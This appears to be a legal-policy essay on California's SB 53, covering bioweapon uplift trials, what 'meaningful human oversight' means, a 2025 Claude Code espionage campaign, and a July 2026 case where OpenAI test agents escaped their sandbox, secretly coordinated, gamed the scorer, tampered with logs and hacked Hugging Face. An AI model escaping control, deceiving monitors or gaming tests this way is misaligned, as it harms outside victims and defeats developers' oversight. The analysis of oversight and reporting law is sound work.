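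Some commentators object that the rule is all-or-nothing. If a model raises the chance of success from 2 to 5 percent across 1,000 attempted attacks, its developer could be liable for all 50 successful attacks, though the model caused only 30. If the model raises the chance from 4 to 5 percent, the developer could escape liability for all ten attacks the model caused. Judge Richard Posner has argued for damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but as of 2011, courts had not adopted this approach in toxic-substance cases.

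Courts might need the rule less often in AI cases if they have logs of the attacker's conversations. The logs would show whether a model gave the attacker useful help, so an uplift trial would mainly be evidence that models can give such help with this sort of work.

### What the trials leave out

SB 53 doesn't limit its weapons category to help for amateurs. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner, so researchers should test realistic attackers. Anthropic made a similar judgment about Claude Mythos 5, which it kept below CB-2 but thought could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors."

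In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). This suggests that a company that tests its model only with novices leaves out an important group of users, though it doesn't show how much Claude helped the scientists or that they intended to make a weapon.

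The laboratory tasks also stop well short of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and tested the tasks separately. It is hard to tell whether a complete attack would show more uplift or less. If an attack had five independent steps and a model multiplied the chance of completing each by 1.25, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by about three. But if even one step remained impossible for novices, the model would not improve their chance of completing the attack. The trial showed no sign that the benefit accumulates across steps, since the pooled ratio for completing the three core tasks together was 1.32, slightly below the figure for a single typical task.

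Trials don't count attacks that people would never have attempted without a model. Researchers pay participants to try, so both groups start at the same size. Outside the laboratory, a model might persuade someone that a difficult project is manageable. If it doubled the number of people who tried and left their success rate unchanged, there would be twice as many attacks, but the relative risk in a trial would be 1. In the laboratory trial, a larger share of people with models started the tasks, which hints at this effect.

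Whether a trial should keep a model's safeguards on depends on which of the developer's activities creates the risk. Hong and colleagues used models without *safety classifiers*, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so their trial is a reasonable guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, a risk that SB 53 covers under "storage". It may overstate the risk from a model that the public can use only with its filters on.

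One model can need both kinds of test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model and explains that Fable is offered to general users with strong biology safeguards, while organizations can apply for access to Mythos. A trial of Fable with its safeguards on wouldn't measure the risk from Mythos.

Safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed the model's filters to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests. Anthropic aimed to stop blocking harmless requests, and the filters still covered work such as virology and toxicology, so the danger may have barely changed. But results from a trial with the original filters would no longer describe the product people were using.

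Trial results go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by November 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. The researchers warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because newer biology tools make fewer mistakes and novices will get better at using them. A company about to release a model can't spend eight weeks in a laboratory and another six months on analysis, so it will usually rely on smaller, faster tests. Anthropic, for example, included a virology uplift trial among its tests of Claude Opus 4.5.

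A company with good trial data would still have to decide how much uplift is material. Hong and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of meaningful uplift for novices, and SB 53 doesn't give a number. Courts already use a relative risk of 2 as a threshold, but they use it to decide what caused a single past event. A smaller increase could matter more to a safety team if many people might attempt an attack or if a successful one could kill thousands.

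## When human involvement is "meaningful": credit scores, dismissed drivers and a hacking campaign

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps a person, which is the main issue for weapons. For cyberattacks and certain crimes, SB 53 depends instead on how much harm a model might do with hardly any help from people. The human-oversight clause covers a frontier model's "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" if that conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human." The Act defines none of these terms, including "cyberattack."

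The words "engaging in conduct" already exclude cases where a model only gives advice, such as explaining a security flaw to a hacker who does everything else. Legislators probably intended this, since they deleted the words "assist in" a cyberattack from the July 2025 draft.

### Oversight, intervention or supervision

Suppose an engineer works at a power company where a model controls the switches. She oversees the model if she can see what it does and stop it. She intervenes if she overrides one of its commands, and she supervises it if she gives it tasks and checks the results. She could oversee the model for a ten-hour shift without intervening. Someone who doesn't supervise the model, such as a cleaner, could still intervene by unplugging it.

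In ordinary English, "no" applies to every item in a list joined by "or," so meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision is each enough to take conduct outside California's clause. The first version of New York's RAISE Act referred only to "no meaningful human intervention," so California's two extra nouns give a developer two more grounds for arguing that the clause doesn't apply. "Meaningful" almost certainly applies to all three nouns, because courts usually read an adjective at the head of a list that way. If it applied only to "oversight," a single human keystroke would count as "intervention" and take an attack outside the clause.

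The drafting history gives some idea of how much involvement is meaningful. SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53 both covered models that acted with "limited" human involvement. Checking on a model twice a day is limited oversight, so the older wording would have covered that model. Under the enacted text, the state would have to argue that checking twice a day isn't meaningful oversight. But legislators didn't write "no human oversight", so the clause can cover a model even if a person provides some oversight.

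It is also unclear whether oversight only has to exist, whether someone has to exercise it, or whether it has to be capable of changing the outcome. If the engineer's screen shows every command but she is asleep, the oversight exists but nobody is exercising it. If she is awake but the model issues 900 commands an hour, she has four seconds to review each one. If she has plenty of time but the stop button needs her manager's password, she can only watch. It would be strange to call the oversight meaningful in any of these cases. But an alert engineer with a working stop button might approve every command because they all look sensible. She has surely provided meaningful oversight, even though the model did exactly what it would have done without her. The most plausible test is therefore whether she could have changed the outcome.

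A court would also have to decide how much conduct to consider at once. If a model works alone for four hours between two human approvals, the court would find human involvement only if it looked beyond those four hours.

### Whose oversight counts

The oversight in this clause must come from someone on the model's side, such as its developer, its user or whoever else is running it. The clause refers only to "human" oversight, while the next item in the same list covers a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user." Because legislators named particular people there, a court could infer that any human counts here. But nobody would conclude that an attack falls outside the law because a hospital's security staff noticed it and saved half the wards, even though they are humans and their intervention was meaningful.

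Counting the developer as a source of human oversight also causes problems. A company that monitors its chatbot for misuse could argue that the model never acts without oversight, and the clause would then exclude most attacks made through the company's own service. It makes more sense to treat monitoring as a precaution. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their precautions separately, so a company that watches its users carefully would report the risk and explain how monitoring reduces it.

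The hardest case is a user who is also the criminal. The Act elsewhere uses "oversight" for something protective. In the copy of the law that AGORA publishes, a large developer's framework must address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a similar passage from the governor's working group about mechanisms "designed to ensure their safety." A burglar doesn't provide oversight of a burglary in that sense. But a gang leader does supervise a burglary in the ordinary sense of the word, and supervision is enough to take conduct outside the clause.

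### Murder without malice

The comparison with a human criminal is awkward because a crime usually requires a mental state as well as conduct. In California, murder requires malice, which roughly means an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for human life. Theft usually requires an intention to keep what one takes. A nurse who gives 60 patients a fatal dose because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle has not committed murder, but the same act would be murder if she knew what was in the bottle.

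Now suppose a model controls the hospital's drug pumps and gives the same 60 doses. A court could ignore mental states and consider only what the model did, and the word "conduct" gives this reading some support. But that reading would treat every fatal mistake as murder and every misdirected payment as theft, even though a human who made the same mistakes would be guilty of neither.

At the other extreme, a developer might argue that a model has no mind and so cannot commit murder. That would leave much of the list of crimes with no effect. It also conflicts with the committee's explanation that models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting" and so "have the potential to commit crimes."

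A more workable approach is to ask what a jury would infer about a human who had the same information and took the same steps. The court then wouldn't have to decide whether the model is conscious. Juries can't observe human intent directly either, so they normally infer it from what a person knew and did. If the model's records contain the correct label and a calculation that the dose would kill, and the model then switched off the alarm, a jury would readily find malice in a nurse who did the same. If a broken sensor had reported the wrong drug, the jury would probably find an accident.

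This approach still produces a strange result when a user lies to the model. Suppose a user poses as a bank's security chief and tells a model to move $2 billion out of the bank's accounts, claiming it is an authorized test. A human employee who believed that story would lack the intent required for theft. The model's conduct might not be theft either, even though the user is plainly a thief. The state could try to combine the user's intent with the model's conduct. But the more of the plan the user supplies, the more easily the developer can argue that the user was supervising the model.

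This problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because the clause lists them separately and doesn't compare the model's conduct to a human's. A model that breaks into a network on false instructions has still engaged in a cyberattack.

The list of crimes is also short. It omits manslaughter, so a model that kills 60 people through what would be gross carelessness in a human is probably outside the clause. It omits arson and vandalism too, so a model that wrecked a $3 billion refinery it had permission to operate might have committed none of the four crimes. Its developer could argue that there was no cyberattack either, because the model already had access.

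### Token reviewers in Europe

European judges have more experience with the idea of meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right has a few exceptions.

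A company could easily evade this rule by paying someone to click "approve" on every computer recommendation. European regulators therefore issued guidelines, last revised in 2018, on what a reviewer must be able to do. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the involvement must be more than symbolic, and that the reviewer needs both the authority and the competence to change the decision. The engineer who lacks the manager's password fails this test because they don't have the authority. A temp who has the password but can't read the screen also fails, for lack of competence.

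The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this kind of review in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride companies Uber and Ola. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that after its software flagged the drivers, two members of its risk team looked into each case. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a lower court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" in 2021, partly because the two employees had to agree.

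The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers because, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and nothing showed that it had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The reviews were only a "symbolic act," as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) puts it. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held an in-person interview with the driver first, which made real human involvement plausible.

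The Ola case was mainly about drivers' requests for information, including how the company calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, which summarizes the ruling, repeats the principle that monitoring must be "not just a token act." According to Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024), the court treated several of the two companies' processes, including ride assignment and price calculation, as automated decisions.

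In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered an automated process with a human at the end. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how her score worked, SCHUFA told her the score but kept most of the method secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

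The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether someone got credit. A German court had found that a bank would almost always refuse a loan if the score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score worked. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was far from obvious that a score was a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's account of how heavily lenders depended on the score.

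The court in SCHUFA moved the "decision" to a point before any bank employee was involved. Nobody disputed that a computer produced the scores, so the judgment isn't really about the quality of human review. A California court could interpret "conduct" in a similar way, treating a model's four hours of unsupervised work as the conduct and the human approval that followed as a separate event.

Regulators have also dealt with decisions that no human reviewed. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for not telling drivers enough about it. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention." The events took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the European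 Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber maintains that its policies include human reviews, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. If such reviews took place, a court may have to decide whether they were meaningful.

### A safeguard or an accomplice

These rulings would be most useful in California if an honest business lost track of its own model. Suppose an investment firm lets a model make payments, and the employee meant to stop bad ones clicks "approve" 900 times an hour. Over one weekend, the model drains $2 billion from clients' accounts. Under the reasoning in the Uber case, someone would have to explain what the employee looked at and what would have led the employee to refuse a payment.

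These European tests are less useful when the human is a criminal, because European law has a different purpose. Article 22 protects individuals from the errors and biases of machines, so it treats the human reviewer as a safeguard. The Uber court considered whether drivers could give their side of the story, which is irrelevant when a hacker shuts down a hospital. A skilled hacker also passes the regulators' test easily, because he has the authority to stop the attack, is competent to know what it will do, and has more than a token involvement in it.

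The burden of proof may differ too. Uber lost partly because it couldn't explain what its reviewers had done. In a case under SB 53, the Attorney General would probably have to prove that human involvement was missing, and the person who knows most about that involvement could be a hacker in another country.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented test of the clause so far. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned the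 accounts as it found them.

SB 53 was not yet in force, and Anthropic described stolen data but no deaths. But suppose the same group had run the same kind of operation against hospitals in 2026, and 60 patients had died.

The state could first argue that people did little of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. By those figures, people accounted for roughly 1 to 14 percent of the working time. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which nobody could have checked one by one. Anthropic itself used the phrase "minimal human oversight."

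The developer could reply that the share of work is a poor measure of supervision. An architect can supervise a building without laying a brick. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic counted "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign. Even six decisions for each of 30 targets would come to only 180, but they were the decisions that mattered most. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords. Anthropic's report refers to minimal oversight, but it also has a heading about "human supervision."

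The SCHUFA judgment suggests deciding between these arguments by looking at how often the operators rejected Claude's proposals. Their approval looks like a formality if they accepted nearly everything, but they were plainly in charge if they rejected a third. Anthropic didn't publish the rejection rate.

On the ordinary meaning of the words, the developer probably has the better case. The operators knew what they were approving and could have stopped the attack at several points. Oversight only has to be meaningful, not close, to take the attack outside the clause. The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" also helps the developer, because "limited" would have described this campaign almost perfectly. Anthropic contrasts the campaign with earlier intrusions, reported in the summer of 2025, in which people were "very much still in the loop." Those would fall outside the clause even more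 clearly.

The state's strongest reply is based on the law's purpose. In SB 53's opening findings, legislators expressed concern about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses" as well as malfunctions, and mentioned AI-enabled hacking. The committee likewise warned that state-sponsored groups could use models to attack power grids. Every malicious use involves a malicious user, so if that user's involvement takes an attack outside the law, the Act leaves out many of the attacks that legislators had in mind. A court that accepts this argument could hold that human involvement is meaningful only if it might protect the victims.

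The two readings give these results, assuming that the attack does enough harm and that the model hasn't escaped anyone's control:

| What the humans do | Covered if any operator's involvement counts? | Covered if only protective involvement counts? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal types one instruction and goes to bed | Probably | Yes |
| Spies approve four to six major steps, as in 2025 | Probably not | Yes |
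| A gang approves every command | No | Yes |
| A firm's employee approves 900 payments an hour without reading them | Probably | Probably |
| An engineer closely watches an authorized security test that goes wrong | No | No |

The drawbacks of the protective reading are that it departs from the everyday meaning of "supervision" and comes close to restoring coverage of supervised cyberattacks, which legislators removed in September 2025. A judge who thought the everyday meaning led to a foolish result might still feel bound to leave the repair to the Legislature.

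### When supervision helps the developer

Without that reading, a developer's duties would depend on how closely the attackers supervised its model. Suppose two gangs use the same model to attack the same hospital system, and each attack kills 60 patients. The first gang gives the model a target and leaves, so the developer has to assess the risk beforehand and report the deaths afterward. Neither duty clearly applies to the second attack if that gang approves each step.

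A developer could even design its model so that attacks fall outside the definition. If the model paused every ten minutes to ask the user whether to continue, every attacker would have to supervise it. The pauses would slow attackers down a little, but a determined gang would keep clicking "yes," so it would be odd for the developer's assessment to leave out the risk because of them.

Metikoš has a similar complaint about European law. The Amsterdam court ruled that people have a right to an explanation only when a decision is fully automated, although an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human finally makes. The rules in both systems depend on whether a human was involved, which is a poor measure of how much the machine contributed.

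SB 53 narrows the gap somewhat elsewhere, because its weapons category has no condition about human involvement. Its category for models that evade control seems not to apply to the 2025 hacking campaign, since the spies themselves got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security firms, and the model did roughly what they wanted.

The forward-looking part of the definition probably helps more. A safety team has to consider what attackers might do, and a model that works well with six human approvals may soon work with none. If even a few attackers are likely to let it run unsupervised, the developer has a risk to assess, even if everyone else supervises it closely. The gap therefore matters most for models that are dangerous when experts use them but still too unreliable to run on their own, and for reports about attacks that have already happened.

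After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic expected many more attackers to adopt the same techniques, and thought that groups with less experience and money might now be able to run attacks on this scale. If attacks become that easy to run, more of them may fall within the clause, because a criminal's attention is limited. Someone who runs one attack in an eight-hour night can watch all of it. Someone who runs 40 has 12 minutes for each, about as long as one of the longer reviews in Anthropic's first example. With 400 attacks, each gets 72 seconds, which is hard to call meaningful supervision on any reading.

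Applying the clause to a real attack would require evidence of what the attacker was doing in those minutes. Anthropic could estimate this from the speed and pattern of requests to its service. But if an attacker runs a downloaded frontier model on a private computer, the model's developer has no such records and may never learn whether anyone was watching.

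## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of AI agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. No one had asked them to attack the company, whereas the spies who used Claude in 2025 chose the targets themselves and approved each major step. The Hugging Face attack had almost every feature that SB 53 associates with a machine acting alone, yet state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

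### What happened

An *agent* is a running copy of a model with a task and some tools, so two or three models can power hundreds of agents. OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit security flaws. It turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking and put the agents in separate *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments with no direct access to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports one exception, an internal service that fetched software from public libraries.

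The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials.

The agents also worked together, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

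Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED reports that they happened within hours, while California says the attack lasted about two and a half days. Both accounts could be right if most of the activity came in a burst.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system that had carried it out "end to end." The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

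On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to the state's later complaint, OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned on two days, but OpenAI let them return twice because the first data were inadequate, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report. The 91-page report came out on August 26, the same day as a 37-page report by OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report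 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Fortune reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between July 7 and July 13. The web version of the investigators' report gives a longer period, starting on June 26. Both periods exclude May, when, according to Brandon Pho in Mission Local, OpenAI had already noticed irregular activity. Pho also reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded.

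The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's staff could have seen or stopped, which is what a court would want to know about human oversight.

### Three categories that require harm

In July, when little about the breach was public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the reporting rules to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They noted that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, so whether the breach qualifies should be the same in all three states. They ruled out three of the definition's four categories because each requires actual harm on a scale the breach didn't reach.

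The loss-of-control category, which seems the closest fit, applies only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was reported hurt. The category for stolen or altered weights has the same condition. California alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Even if they had used that access to copy a model's weights, OpenAI would not have had to report it under this category unless someone had died or been injured as a result.

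The third category is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena read it as requiring more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. On the looser reading, the state could argue that a catastrophic risk materialized here in a mild form. But it would first have to show that OpenAI's testing created a material risk of a disaster. Showing this is also the main difficulty with the deception category.

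### Hidden messages and altered logs

The fourth category does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has put in place, if the deception also meets two further conditions.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this but weren't sure. It was unclear from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Perhaps they had just used every available method to finish the task.

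The August investigation supplied much of the missing information, though some findings help the state's case more than others. The message board bypassed a control, the isolation OpenAI had imposed. But evading a control isn't always deceptive. Two prisoners who shout to each other through a wall, for example, may break the rules without deceiving the guard.

The attempts to trick the scoring program were plainly deceptive. OpenAI would have a weak defense if it replied that they deceived a program rather than the company, because someone who puts fake coins in a vending machine cheats its owner even if no human is fooled. A better defense is that a scoring program measures how well a model performs and doesn't control or monitor it.

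The logs are the state's best evidence, because developers use logs to monitor their models. Pho reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Greenblatt more cautiously describes agents "trying to tamper with logs" as part of the effort to fool the scorer. OpenAI could therefore argue that the tampering was meant to get a better score, not to escape monitoring. This argument seems fairly weak, because an employee who falsifies a safety record to win a bonus still misleads anyone who relies on it. The statute also doesn't clearly require the deception to succeed, so a failed attempt may be enough.

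### What the test was designed to bring out

The deception must also take place "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If so, the breach was not reportable under this category, however deceptive the agents were.

Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking on set exercises, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

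OpenAI could answer that hacking usually involves some deception, such as using another person's password, so a test of hacking is partly a test of deception. But in ExploitGym the agents were supposed to attack the exercises, not OpenAI. OpenAI's decision to turn off the safety filters doesn't change this, because the filters were meant to block hacking.

The exclusion would fit an earlier Anthropic test better. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. If the model had deceived Anthropic to get out, the company could have said that it had asked for an escape, but it would have had more trouble explaining the steps beyond that request.

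KQED's reading would also exempt many of the incidents that a reporting law most needs to cover. Developers often test their newest models with the fewest restrictions, and under that reading they would not have to report what went wrong during those tests.

### When an incident demonstrates more risk

The last condition is that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy. The breach caused no physical injury and limited financial harm, so they thought it fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. They also pointed out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible mistakes more serious.

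The word "demonstrates" matters because the breach only had to reveal that the risk of a catastrophe was higher than previously thought, not increase that risk. Similarly, an engine failure on a test flight may show that an aircraft is more dangerous than its engineers thought, without making it more dangerous.

SB 53 doesn't specify what the risk must be higher than. The developer's most recent assessment is a natural baseline, but using it could benefit a company that already knew about a danger. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous before the attack. OpenAI could use that allegation to argue that the attack revealed no increase in risk, because it had already taken the danger into account.

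The law also doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is material. Suppose a company estimates a one in 10,000 chance that its tests will cause a catastrophe this year, and an incident raises that estimate to one in 1,000. The risk is ten times higher, but the chance of no catastrophe is still 99.9 percent. A tenfold increase should probably count as material because the harms the law covers are so large. In practice, a company will rarely have figures this precise.

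The limited damage at Hugging Face is also a poor guide to the risk. The agents chose the company because they thought it might have the answers to their test. If they had expected to find the answers on a hospital's network, they might have broken in there. But they were looking for information, not trying to cause damage, so OpenAI has some basis for saying that even a hospital would have kept running.

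The August evidence makes the state's argument much stronger. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but they coordinated in secret, and hundreds of them attacked an outside company before OpenAI understood what was happening. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself said that month that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems." Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot."

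OpenAI's best remaining argument rests on the words "in a manner," which require the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk. Most of the deception that investigators found was about cheating on a test. But the agents used the same message board for the cheating and the attack, so the two are hard to separate.

| Element | What was public in July | After the August 26 reports |
|---|---|---|
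| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Possible, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell | Probably met |
| Aimed at controls or monitoring | Possible, since the agents escaped the sandbox | Probably met, mainly because of the logs |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior | Probably met | Probably met |
| Demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Disputed, but considerably stronger |

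The August evidence seems to somewhat favor the argument that OpenAI had to report the breach, though a company could disagree in good faith, and a court might too.

Arnold and Llerena complain that the rule is circular, because a report is meant to start a thorough investigation, but a company may have to complete one before anyone can tell whether the incident is reportable. The breach is a good example. The public learned about the logs only because OpenAI chose to give outsiders access. Even a mandatory report would have had to include little more than the date, a short summary and the reasons the incident qualified.

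### The emergency office and its critics

Cal OES, the office that receives these reports, gave its position at a legislative hearing on August 10. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had revealed the message board on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference, but the two detailed reports did not come out until August 26. Snow's answer was easier to defend at the hearing than it would have been after those reports.

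A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to force a report whenever an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That is right. If a criminal tricks an OpenAI employee into giving up a password and steals the payroll, no model has done anything. But OpenAI's models carried out the Hugging Face breach, so even a narrow law can cover it.

The office's view wouldn't bind a court. California judges give more weight to an agency's interpretation when the agency has explained it carefully and held it consistently, so they would probably give little weight to a remark at a hearing. The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, could also interpret the law differently.

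At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." This is partly because the law lets each company decide for itself whether an event qualifies and keeps the reports confidential. Silence could therefore mean that nothing happened, that a company did not report a qualifying event, or that it read the definition narrowly.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but that the work wasn't finished. He later told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He may be right, because SB 1047 would have required companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including those in which a model autonomously did something its user hadn't requested. The state wouldn't have had to prove deception, but it would still have had to show that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a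 critical harm. It would therefore have faced much the same argument about how dangerous the breach was.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53, which required no proof of increased risk, would have made reporting even more likely.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, was more concerned with prevention. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models. He thought METR and Redwood had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organizational failures. A reporting duty alone wouldn't have fixed the sandbox, though a report on the irregular activity in May might have led someone to inspect it.

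Newsom's office replied that the governor had signed SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Everything but the damage

Apart from the amount of harm, the breach fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk unusually well. Whether OpenAI had to report it is a separate question.

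The human-oversight clause applies to cyberattacks, and breaking into a company's servers with stolen credentials is a cyberattack by any ordinary definition. OpenAI's staff started the test and supervised an exercise in a sandbox, which OpenAI might say counts as supervising the agents. But the staff didn't choose Hugging Face as a target or approve the break-in. If OpenAI's account is right, they didn't know about the attack, so they couldn't change its outcome.

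The one possible complication is California's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" evidence in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. If staff had the evidence in front of them, OpenAI could argue that oversight existed and that people failed to use it. This would be an awkward defense, and probably a bad one, because staff who ignore or miss such evidence haven't meaningfully overseen the agents. Hugging Face's staff did intervene, but they were defending the victim, so their work shouldn't take the attack outside the clause.

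The Hugging Face breach had no criminal user, so it falls within the "no meaningful human oversight" clause whether a court counts any operator's involvement as oversight or only involvement that might protect the victims. The 2025 espionage campaign was harder to classify because the people supervising Claude were also the criminals.

The breach also fits the category for a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." OpenAI was both developer and user, and the agents left the sandbox it had put them in. OpenAI could presumably have shut the agents down once it knew about them, but by then they had already evaded its control.

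"Materially contribute" is also easy to apply here. In a case about weapon instructions, a court has to separate the model's help from the attacker's own work and what the attacker could have found online. In this breach, the agents found the flaw, picked the target and carried out the attack, and nobody else was trying to break into Hugging Face at their request. The public-information exclusion is irrelevant because the harm came from the agents' actions, not from information they gave anyone.

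The breach is one of the easier cases to classify as a "single incident," despite the number of agents, because they coordinated an attack on one company through a shared message board. If 700 agents had attacked 700 companies independently, OpenAI could have argued that there were 700 incidents.

The breach meets every part of the definition except the size of the harm. No deaths or injuries were reported, and Hugging Face disclosed nothing close to the $1 billion damage threshold. If the company had spent $10 million on investigating the breach and repairing its systems, it would have reached 1 percent of that threshold.

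The definition concerns the *risk* of harm, though, so a small breach can still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. When OpenAI next assesses the models it uses internally, it would have trouble leaving out an autonomous cyberattack by agents that had escaped its control. The limited harm in July matters mostly to what OpenAI had to report afterward, and much less to what it has to assess now.

### California's lawsuit

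California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to its Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

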